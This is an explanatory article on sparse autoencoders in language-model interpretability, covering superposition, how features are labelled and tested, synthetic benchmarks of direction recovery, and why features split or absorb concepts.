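# Interpreting sparse features: why sparsity does not guarantee meaning, and how features split or combine concepts

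## What a sparse feature is and what it means to interpret one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active units, called features, and then rebuilds the snapshot from the list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, hope that each feature stands for one thing a person can recognise. They could then read the list almost as a set of labels, such as "French text", "end of a sentence" or "a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge".

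A feature here is a learned unit of the SAE, and many papers call this unit a latent. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and check, such as "the word starts with S". Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that whether a unit matches a concept has to be tested.

### Neurons, superposition and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, as a vector of numbers called the activation vector. In some parts of the network, each of these numbers is the output of one neuron. Neurons are hard to interpret individually because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and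 Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. This overlap loses little information when the concepts are rare and the readout has a threshold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts stored in a single number $h$. The first concept adds 1 to $h$ and the second subtracts 1. The readout for the first concept is $h$ when $h$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the readout for the second applies the same rule to $-h$. This fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one in ten thousand, and the readout captures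 about 99% of the variance of each concept. A linear readout never captures more than 50%, however rare the concepts are, because its estimate of the first concept also changes whenever the second appears.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. If two concepts lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with the example of a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common contexts, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires on one context, the model predicts the next word with certainty there and splits its prediction evenly among three words elsewhere, for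 an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires on two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss falls to about 0.7, so mixing concepts helps even when there is no shortage of directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

SAEs also rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the length of the activation vector along this direction gives the concept's strength. An activation vector would then be roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by its concept's strength. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some. The weak version has decent support. Cases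 such as the days of the week count against the strong version, because some models seem to arrange them on a circle in a plane, though Shi and colleagues note that correlated straight directions squeezed into one layer could also produce a circle. An SAE can use only straight directions, so it will approximate a curved representation with several features, none of which captures the whole curve.

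### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take an activation vector $x$. The encoder gives every feature $i$ a direction $e_i$ and a bias $c_i$, and computes how strongly the feature fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

The dot product measures how far $x$ points along the encoder direction, after subtracting a learned offset $b$ that all features share. ReLU is the nonlinearity: it passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the vector. Each feature has a second direction $d_i$, usually of length 1, and adds it in proportion to its activation:

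$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder direction decides when the feature fires, and the decoder direction is what it contributes when it does. Some designs force the two to be equal and some do not. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a reconstruction error plus a sparsity cost:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, the summed size of the activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate.

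An SAE needs some sparsity constraint because its width, the number of features, normally exceeds the dimension of $x$, often many times over. Bricken and colleagues rewrote 512 neurons as 4,096 features, which amounts to solving 512 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Such a system has infinitely many solutions, and the problem is tractable only if nearly all the unknowns are required to be zero. Stronger solvers than a one-step encoder exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover information that the language model itself cannot access.

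An invented example with two dimensions and four features shows the whole cycle. Let the encoder and decoder directions coincide, with the offset and biases at zero:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with $x = (3, -2)$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | $(1, 0)$ | 3 | 3 |
| Number | $(0, 1)$ | −2 | 0 |
| Computer code | $(-1, 0)$ | −3 | 0 |
| End of sentence | $(0, -1)$ | 2 | 2 |

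Two features are active, and the decoder returns $3 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0, -1) = (3, -2)$, the original vector. A full stop in a French text might produce this vector. The same set of directions represents a French comment inside a program poorly, because the first and third directions cancel when both concepts are equally strong.

The L1 penalty spoils the perfect score a little. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the exact solution costs nothing in error and $0.2 \times 5 = 1.00$ in penalty. Lower both activations by 0.1, to 2.9 and 1.9, and the error rises to 0.02 while the penalty drops to 0.96, for a total of 0.98. Training therefore prefers activations that are slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Charging for the number of active features instead of their size would avoid this, but a count does not change under small adjustments, so ordinary gradient training gets no signal from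 it. Barez and colleagues give the main ways around the problem alongside the original penalty:

- The L1 penalty charges for activation size and lets training settle which features are worth their price.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets all others to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, $k$ per input on average, so that a complicated input can have more active features than a simple one.
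- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, with values above it passing unchanged and the rest going to zero.

In every case the researcher tracks L0, the average number of features active on one input, and explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Neither metric measures whether a feature corresponds to a concept.

### From strongest texts to a name

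A trained SAE has thousands or millions of numbered features without labels. The standard way to label one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and write down what they have in common. Researchers usually do this on a dashboard, a page that gathers information about one feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. It highlights the tokens that activate the feature, here in a passage about how cooking modifies starch. A histogram shows the spread of activation strengths, and two lists show the words that the decoder direction makes more or less likely as output. The promoted words include "food", "Foods", "product" and "consumer", and the suppressed ones are a mix of Italian, French and German fragments.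 A reader would probably label the feature "food" without investigating further.

That label summarises the feature's strongest activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The same feature fires more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The paper displays passages from the top 20 for each feature. Whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right name depends on whether one counts the weak activations, and one cannot decide that from the top 20 passages.

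### Three things a name can claim

Someone who calls a feature "the apostrophe feature" may mean that it fires only on apostrophes, that it fires on all apostrophes, or that the model uses it when handling apostrophes. The first is a claim about precision, the share of the feature's activations on which the concept is present. The second is a claim about recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. The third is a claim about use, which neither precision nor recall measures. A feature can also have high precision and low recall. If it fires on 100 tokens, 95 of them apostrophes, in a text with 500 apostrophes, its precision is 95% and its recall is 19%.

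The apostrophe feature is a real example from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Its strong activations are nearly all on apostrophes, with some other punctuation among the weak ones, so its precision is good. Its recall is poor because other features take over in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". When Cunningham and colleagues removed the feature, the prediction that dropped most was the token "s", which fits possessives and words like "let's". "Apostrophe before an s" would probably have been a better name, but reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly would hardly have suggested it, because they leave out the apostrophes the feature missed. For each feature they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues sought to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active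 and that changing the feature changes behaviour, but not that the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

Testing recall requires labelled examples, and the standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the full activation vector to predict whether a labelled concept is present. If the probe succeeds where the feature fails, the information was there and the feature missed it. A k-sparse probe may use only $k$ chosen features (or neurons, in older work), so it measures how concentrated the concept is. With $k = 1$, it tests whether one feature is enough. A linear probe can do badly even when the information is present, as in the two-concepts-in-one-number example, where both concepts are nearly always recoverable. A high score also does not prove that the network uses the concept, since even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly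 readable.

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers set the feature to zero, which amounts to subtracting its contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation vector, and measure how the model's output changes. In the invented example, ablating "French text" turns $(3, -2)$ into $(0, -2)$. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction, or fix the feature at a chosen strength, and check for the behaviour that the feature's name predicts. Barez and colleagues treat ablation as a test of necessity and activating the feature alone as a test of sufficiency. A weak ablation effect is ambiguous because other features may represent the same concept.

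A neuron can detect a concept even when the model makes little use of that neuron. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, used sparse probes to find single neurons that detect French text in models of very different sizes. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

### The early results

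Early SAE papers gave grounds for optimism. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and compared the features with neurons, random directions and the output of two older decomposition methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). They scored each by how well a language model could predict its activations from a written description. SAE features scored clearly higher in early layers, about the same as ICA by layer 4, and barely better than the alternatives in the last layer. The researchers also edited activations on sentences like "Alice gave a snack to …", where the model has to supply the right name, and needed fewer edits with SAE features than with PCA components to shift the answer. But individual scores could be low, and features did not always match a single concept. Among the first five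 features of one dictionary, the highest score was 0.57, for a feature described as the number 5 plus weaker activity on personal names and some nouns.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and more monosemantic than the model's neurons. They also described features splitting into narrower ones as width grew. They took no position on whether models are truly composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact.

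In 2024, Templeton and colleagues eased much of the worry about whether SAEs would scale to large models. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. Others fired on security flaws in code or on descriptions of deception. However, 65% of the features in the largest SAE did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

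Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for how well an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues also lacked a gold standard and used the training loss, which is reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. They reported that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

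## Why a sparse code need not be a meaningful one

Neither term of the training loss measures meaning, but under some conditions the sparse code with the lowest loss matches the concepts. A two-dimensional example is enough to show when it does and when it doesn't.

### Two concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores one concept along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0, 1)$, each at strength 1, and only one of them occurs on any input. An SAE with decoder directions along these two axes reconstructs every input with a single feature at strength 1. Its L1 cost is 1 per input, leaving out the constant $\lambda$. Now rotate the decoder directions by 45 degrees. The first concept becomes

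$$(1, 0) = 0.71 \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} + 0.71 \cdot \frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The reconstruction is still perfect, but two features are active and the sparsity penalty is 1.41. The second concept has the same penalty, although it needs a third feature along $(-1, 1)$ because ReLU does not allow negative activations. Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty gives a reason to choose between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives this intuition for why a sparsity penalty can turn arbitrary axes into candidate features. If inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations make the code less sparse.

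The result reverses if the two concepts always occur together. Every activation vector is then $(1, 1)$, and separate features have an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Switching from an L1 penalty to TopK does not help, because the combination also uses fewer active features, one instead of two. According to Zhao, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate concepts that always co-occur in the training activations.

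Most real pairs of concepts fall somewhere in between. Suppose each concept sometimes occurs alone and sometimes with the other. Adding a combined feature to the two separate ones lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41 on every input with both concepts and changes nothing on other inputs. An SAE with a feature to spare therefore benefits from the combination even if the concepts occur together only by chance.

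If the second concept never occurs without the first, two features are enough to lower the sparsity penalty. One represents the first concept alone and the other represents the combination. The penalty is then 1 for inputs with only the first concept and 1.41 for inputs with both, compared with 1 and 2 for the two true directions. But the feature for the first concept no longer activates on inputs that contain both. As with the apostrophe feature, its strongest activations would not show that it misses these inputs.

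### What recovery requires

The classical theory of sparse recovery gives conditions under which an L1 penalty identifies the right active directions. In the version Zhao sketches, each activation vector must be an exact sum of $k$ directions from a fixed dictionary, and $k$ times the largest overlap between any two directions must be small. Overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Under these conditions, no small group of wrong directions can combine to approximate a right one.

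An SAE's task is harder because it must learn the dictionary as well as the code. It also computes the code in one step, whereas classical methods solve an optimisation problem for each input. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this one-step encoding itself causes failures. When directions overlap heavily, a small change in the activation vector can greatly change the best sparse code, and an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU has trouble reproducing such jumps.

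For features to match concepts, then, at least the following has to hold:

- The concepts vary separately. If a child concept never occurs without its parent, the parent's feature tends to skip the child's cases, which is feature absorption. If separable concepts often occur together, one feature may store their sum, which makes it a composite feature.
- The width and L0 fit the data. An SAE with too few features blends correlated concepts (feature hedging), and a badly chosen L0 can also cause blending. With more features than it needs, an SAE can divide one concept among several of them (feature splitting).
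- The activations really are sparse sums of straight directions. Where they are not, no width or L0 will make individual features match what the model represents.

This section discusses the assumption about sparse sums, since the topics of later sections (absorption, composite features, hedging and splitting) make little sense without it.

### Curved and dense representations

The weekday circle mentioned earlier is the best-known counterexample to the idea that features are straight directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to search for representations that do not break down into separate one-dimensional parts, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition, such as working out which day comes four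 days after Friday. This evidence matters because points can lie on a circle without the model using the circle to compute anything. The circle is still under discussion, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) returns to the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL.

An SAE applied to such a circle could appear to work very well. With seven features, one for each day of the week, each input would activate only one feature, and each feature would have an obvious name. But these names would leave out the order of the days and the fact that Sunday leads back to Monday, which the addition depends on. Features can therefore be sparse and monosemantic and still leave out the structure that the model computes with.

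A quantity that varies continuously around a circle also has no correct number of features. Suppose the SAE has $n$ evenly spaced directions. The sparsity penalty is 1 for a point lying exactly on one of them and $1/\cos(180°/n)$ for a point halfway between two neighbours, which is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen. Each increase in width lowers the penalty slightly, so a wider SAE would divide the circle into narrower arcs even though the model has no boundaries at those divisions.

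Dense representations violate the assumption in another way. Many SAEs contain features that fire on a large share of inputs, and researchers have suspected that these are artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these features tend to come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. We would expect such pairs if the quantity they represent can be positive or negative, since a ReLU feature can represent only one sign. Some of these features track position in the text, while others relate to part of speech or to how spread out the model's next prediction is.

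Sun and colleagues also removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained new SAEs on the remainder. This suppressed dense features in the new SAEs, which suggests that the density is a property of the activations. If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have appeared again. The result is fairly good evidence that some of what a model represents is active nearly all the time, which would make sparsity unnecessary for meaning as well as insufficient. Representing such a quantity counts against the SAE's sparsity on almost every input, and a researcher who discards frequent features as noise may be discarding something the model uses.

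### Tests with known directions

A common explanation for disappointing SAE results is that real activations are probably not exact sparse sums. Researchers can test how much this explains by generating artificial activations that are exact sparse sums and checking whether an SAE recovers the directions used to build them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, under conditions that favour the SAE in most respects. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 directions, chosen independently from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and scaled by random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, both matching the way the data was built.

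The researchers compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that, for example, the first few hundred features must reconstruct the input on their own. The researchers counted a true direction as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it, a lenient threshold that allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. In one version of the data, all directions were equally frequent. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail found in practice.

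| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that recovered almost none of the directions still explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed frequencies, all four explained 71%, although TopK recovered about five times as many directions as the others. Explained variance alone would not have distinguished the architectures.

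The long-tailed percentages sound somewhat worse than they are, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions. Given the range of frequencies, the most common 8% of directions produce about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. TopK therefore seems to have found most of what matters for reconstruction. The directions it missed are so rare that they hardly affect the loss. A direction at the bottom of the range contributes about 20,000 times less to the reconstruction error than one at the top. But good reconstruction is little help to anyone looking for a rare but important concept, such as a model's plan to deceive.

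In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) studied the original L1 design on a smaller problem, with 256 true directions in 64 dimensions. The set-up comes from Lionel Levine's research agenda on when SAEs recover a dictionary and when they merge parent and child concepts. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, using 20 random starting points for each of ten combinations of width, penalty and share of parent-child pairs. Plascencia counted a dictionary as fully recovered if every true direction had its own feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and counted a feature as a merge if it was almost exactly a weighted sum of two true directions.

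None of the 200 runs achieved full recovery, and none contained a merge. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in every setting, at most 3.6% of the true directions had a matching feature on average. The codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true codes. In the setting without parent-child pairs, for example, about 123 of the 256 features were active on an average input, compared with 8 in the true code. Plascencia calls this outcome diffuse.

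Undertraining does not seem to explain the poor recovery. Doubling the training time in the best-aligned 256-feature setting raised the median cosine between a true direction and its nearest feature only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs with the more usual small-batch training, spread over all 165 combinations in Levine's plan, also produced no recoveries and no merges, though a third of these runs had too few features to recover everything. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 features helped more than other changes, but it raised the share of directions matched only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

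The study is limited evidence about sparse codes, because in all ten settings the average number of active features exceeded the 64 dimensions of the data. With that many active features, near-perfect reconstruction is easy and the code is not usefully sparse. The count includes even minute activations, so the effective number may be lower. The runs do show that an L1 penalty does not guarantee a sparse code. They used the plain design without the additions that later SAEs rely on, a single random draw of the true directions, and a much stricter criterion than that of Korznikov and colleagues.

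When one of two concepts never occurs without the other, Levine's agenda proves that the best possible dictionary contains the parent and the combination, as in the two-dimensional example above. The trained SAEs contained no such merges. Plascencia notes that this does not prove that training missed its optimum, because the theorem concerns an exact solver and two concepts, while the experiment used a one-step encoder and 256 concepts. Still, calculating which dictionary is optimal does not by itself predict what a trained SAE will contain.

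Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies like "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". Concepts are also weakly correlated in general, and some occur much more often than others. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 features, reasoning that SAEs for language models always have fewer features than there are true directions, whose number is unknown.

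They scored each feature as a detector of its closest true direction, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The best architecture they tested, Matryoshka, peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples and individually tuned thresholds, but their score confirms that the information could be read linearly.

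Among the architectures compared, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best but had poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but matched the true directions poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the same concepts into fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap between directions. The other architectures explained less variance, as expected. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, apparently because they could use the accidental overlaps to improve their reconstructions, even though their features matched the true directions less well.

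### Is sparsity to blame, or training?

When concepts were equally frequent, TopK found nearly every direction, using the same data, width and target L0 as the other three architectures. A sparse reconstruction objective can therefore be enough when concepts are independent and equally common, and the other SAEs may have fallen short because of their design or training rather than sparsity itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a similar conclusion from their own benchmark. Its activations are sparse sums by construction, so they place the bottleneck in architectures and training, and want researchers to keep improving both.

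I think a further detail of the experiment supports this reply.

TopK keeps exactly 20 features on every input, although the true number varies and equals 20 on fewer than one input in ten. BatchTopK recovered 3 directions out of 3,200, even though it can vary the number from input to input and so should suit the data better. A closer fit to the data is therefore unlikely to explain TopK's success. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's rigid limit leaves training less room to settle on alternative codes, which is plausible but untested.

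It is less clear how far TopK's advantage extends. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues again found TopK ahead: with 20 active features, the average cosine between a true direction and its nearest feature was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, which came last. Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and metrics, so architecture alone evidently does not determine how well directions are recovered. Explained variance was also more informative in Korznikov and colleagues' runs on this benchmark, where TopK led on both reconstruction and recovery.

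Heavily overlapping directions are a problem for TopK too. Chaudhry and colleagues generated data from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and controlled the overlap by mixing a shared component into every direction. Without the shared component, all the architectures they tried worked reasonably well. With an expected cosine of 0.9 between directions, over 95% of the features in TopK SAEs never fired at typical sparsity levels. This figure probably overstates the problem in practice, because the overlap was extreme and they left out the auxiliary losses that normally revive inactive features. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values were competitive with fully trained ones. They regard TopK's success on synthetic data as an artefact of the simplified setting.

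Better training also cannot help when the code with the lowest loss is the wrong one. If two concepts always occur together, an SAE that minimised its loss perfectly would always combine them. The main experiment by Korznikov and colleagues could not show this, because its concepts were independent. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could vary the correlations, and stronger correlation raised explained variance for most architectures and slightly lowered F1. They also acknowledge that an SAE with fewer features than there are concepts reduces its reconstruction error by mixing concepts. Changing the architecture may still help in such cases, but only if it changes which code has the lowest loss.

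## Feature splitting: one concept spread over several features

Whether a concept gets one feature or several depends partly on how many features the researcher allows. Bricken and colleagues trained wider and wider SAEs on the same one-layer model and found that a single feature in a narrow SAE could become several in a wider one, which they called feature splitting. Their best-documented case is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such a string. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

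Of the three features, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. Its strongest examples contained strings that decode to readable ASCII text, while those of the other two did not. The digit feature also affected the output differently, giving much less support to digits as the next token. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits, so another digit never follows a one-digit token. The narrower features therefore matched real differences in the text, including one that the researchers had not anticipated.

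*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a simpler case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, two features align with the concept "starts with L". One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, and the other on those that start with a capital L.

Splits do not always form a tree. Bricken and colleagues saw some features for technical writing both split and merge as SAE width grew. A general feature for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator" and "theorem". A wider SAE had a version for machine learning texts, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

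### When a split does harm

Splitting the letter L into uppercase and lowercase features matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the model represents L. Both features are easy to identify, and Chanin and colleagues note that the pair may even be more useful than a single feature, depending on the context. The same is true of splitting base64, at least once someone has worked out what the ASCII feature does.

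Splitting makes feature counts misleading. The number of base64 features went from one to three to many while the language model stayed the same, so the count doesn't measure how many kinds of base64 the model distinguishes. Similarly, a claim such as "the model has more features for chemistry than for biology" may only reflect how the SAE allocated its extra width.

Editing a split concept is riskier, because ablating one of its features removes the concept from only some cases. If a researcher ablates the capital L feature and the model still spells lowercase words correctly, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on "starts with L" at all. Steering has a similar problem, since adding one feature's direction also adds whatever is specific to that feature.

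When a concept is split over several features, a circuit, which is a diagram of how features influence one another, can misrepresent it. A circuit traced on a single prompt includes only the features that fired on that prompt, so a mechanism for all words with L may look like a mechanism for lowercase words. A circuit averaged over many prompts spreads the concept's influence over several weaker links, and a diagram that keeps only the strongest links may omit all of them.

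### Detecting a split

If several features share a concept, a classifier that can use all of them should do clearly better than one that can use only the best. Chanin and colleagues turned this into a test based on k-sparse probes. They prompted the Gemma-2-2B model with a spelling exercise, recorded its activations on the word to be spelled, and labelled each word by its first letter. For each letter, the test runs as follows:

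1. Train a linear probe on all features, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. Keep the $k$ features with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on these alone.
3. Raise $k$ one step at a time, from 1 to 15, and measure F1 on words held back from training.
4. Record a split whenever one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

F1 jumps between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ for the letter L but hardly changes for N. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.03 after looking at cases like these, in which a real split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

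This threshold can detect a concept split into a few large parts, but not one split into many small parts. Suppose the features never fire outside the concept, so precision is perfect. A set of features that covers a share $r$ of the concept's cases then has an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$. If two features each cover half of the cases, adding the second raises F1 from 0.67 to 1, which the test easily detects. A feature for a single word that makes up 0.5% of the cases adds at most 0.01, so the test rightly does not count the one-word exceptions typical of absorption as splits. But it would also miss a concept divided evenly among 100 features, because no single feature would add more than 0.02. The test also works only for concepts that someone has already labelled, so it would not have found the ASCII feature.

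Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, Chanin and colleagues found that splitting was more frequent at lower L0. We would expect this if splitting lets an SAE represent an input with fewer active features. For example, the word "lamp" starts with L and is in lowercase. An SAE with separate features for these two concepts needs both of them, while an SAE with a "lowercase l" feature needs only one. This difference matters more at lower L0, where fewer features can be active on an input.

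### Why the L1 objective favours splitting

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives splitting from the training objective. The analysis covers the original L1 design but leaves out the encoder and gives each input the best possible non-negative activations. Dorrell then asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to the activations can lower the loss.

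One answer concerns how features switch off. Take two features, A and B, with an angle $\theta$ between their decoder directions. Let $z_B$ be the activation of B on a given input and $\bar z_B$ its average over all inputs. Now look only at inputs where A is off, and compute

$$\frac{z_B - \bar z_B}{\bar z_B}$$

This ratio is −1 when B is off, 0 when B is at its average and 1 when B is at twice its average. In an optimal dictionary, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the ratio's smallest and largest values on these inputs, and the same must hold with A and B swapped. With more than two features, the condition applies to all the cosines jointly, and the range becomes the convex hull of the observed combinations, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all.

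Sparse, independent concepts easily meet the condition. A and B are sometimes both inactive, so the range starts at −1. B is also sometimes active without A. Its average includes all the inputs on which it is inactive, so almost any such activation is at least twice the average. The range then covers −1 to 1, and the two directions may form any angle. If the two features are never inactive together, the range does not reach −1, and the condition rules out closely aligned directions.

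Parent and child features fail the test. If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", then B is off whenever A is off, so the ratio is −1 on all of these inputs. The condition then requires $-\cos\theta = -1$, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain "dog" and "labrador" features with different directions if "dog" is always active when "labrador" is.

We can see where the saving comes from by moving a little of the parent's direction into the child. With $P$ for the parent, $C$ for the child and a small number $\varepsilon$,

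$$z_P\, d_P + z_C\, d_C = (z_P - \varepsilon z_C)\, d_P + z_C\,(d_C + \varepsilon d_P)$$

Both sides give the same reconstruction. The parent's activation falls by $\varepsilon z_C$, which is possible because the parent is on whenever the child is. The child's direction is now longer by about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, and restoring it to length 1 raises the child's activation by $\varepsilon z_C\cos\theta$. The total activation therefore falls by about $\varepsilon z_C(1 - \cos\theta)$, which is positive unless the directions are identical. However small this change is, it lowers the L1 penalty, so training can reduce the loss by moving away from the hierarchy.

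Giving each breed its own feature, such as one for labradors and one for poodles, removes the problem because at most one of these features fires at a time. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive features are stable at any angle as long as each is off on at least half of the inputs. A "dog" feature that doesn't fire on labradors is stable for the same reason, because it is effectively an "other dogs" feature that never fires together with the labrador feature. In this account, absorption and splitting therefore have the same cause.

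On Dorrell's account, a wide SAE with features for many dog breeds would drop the feature for dogs in general, even if the language model had a general representation of dogs. If so, the lack of a general dog feature in the SAE does not show that the model lacks that representation.

Dorrell also tested the condition on a real SAE, trained with an L1 penalty on the eighth block of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, none of the about 14 million ordered pairs violated it. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed activations from other layers, French or German Wikipedia, or code. In French text, for example, a feature for French loanwords fired whenever a feature for "as" or "like" did, so the loanword feature was a parent of the other.

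The clean result on the training data is reasonable evidence that trained SAEs avoid strict hierarchies, but the pairwise condition is easy to satisfy. If the directions for "labrador" and "dog" are at most 90 degrees apart, the pair passes as long as "labrador" fires at or above its average strength on a single input where "dog" is off. Two features can therefore be nested in nearly all cases and still pass. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, and it describes the ideal solution, which a one-step encoder may not find.

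### Why refinement continues with width

The argument so far explains why narrower features replace a broad one. Dorrell also concludes that, as width increases, this splitting stops only when the data have no more distinct directions.

Suppose an input activates two features with different directions. A new feature that points at this input could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, just as the combined feature along $(1, 1)$ did in the two-dimensional example. If there are enough features, repeating this replacement lowers the loss until every input activates only one feature. Inputs can then share a feature only if they lie on the same ray from the offset $b$, which means they differ in strength but not in direction.

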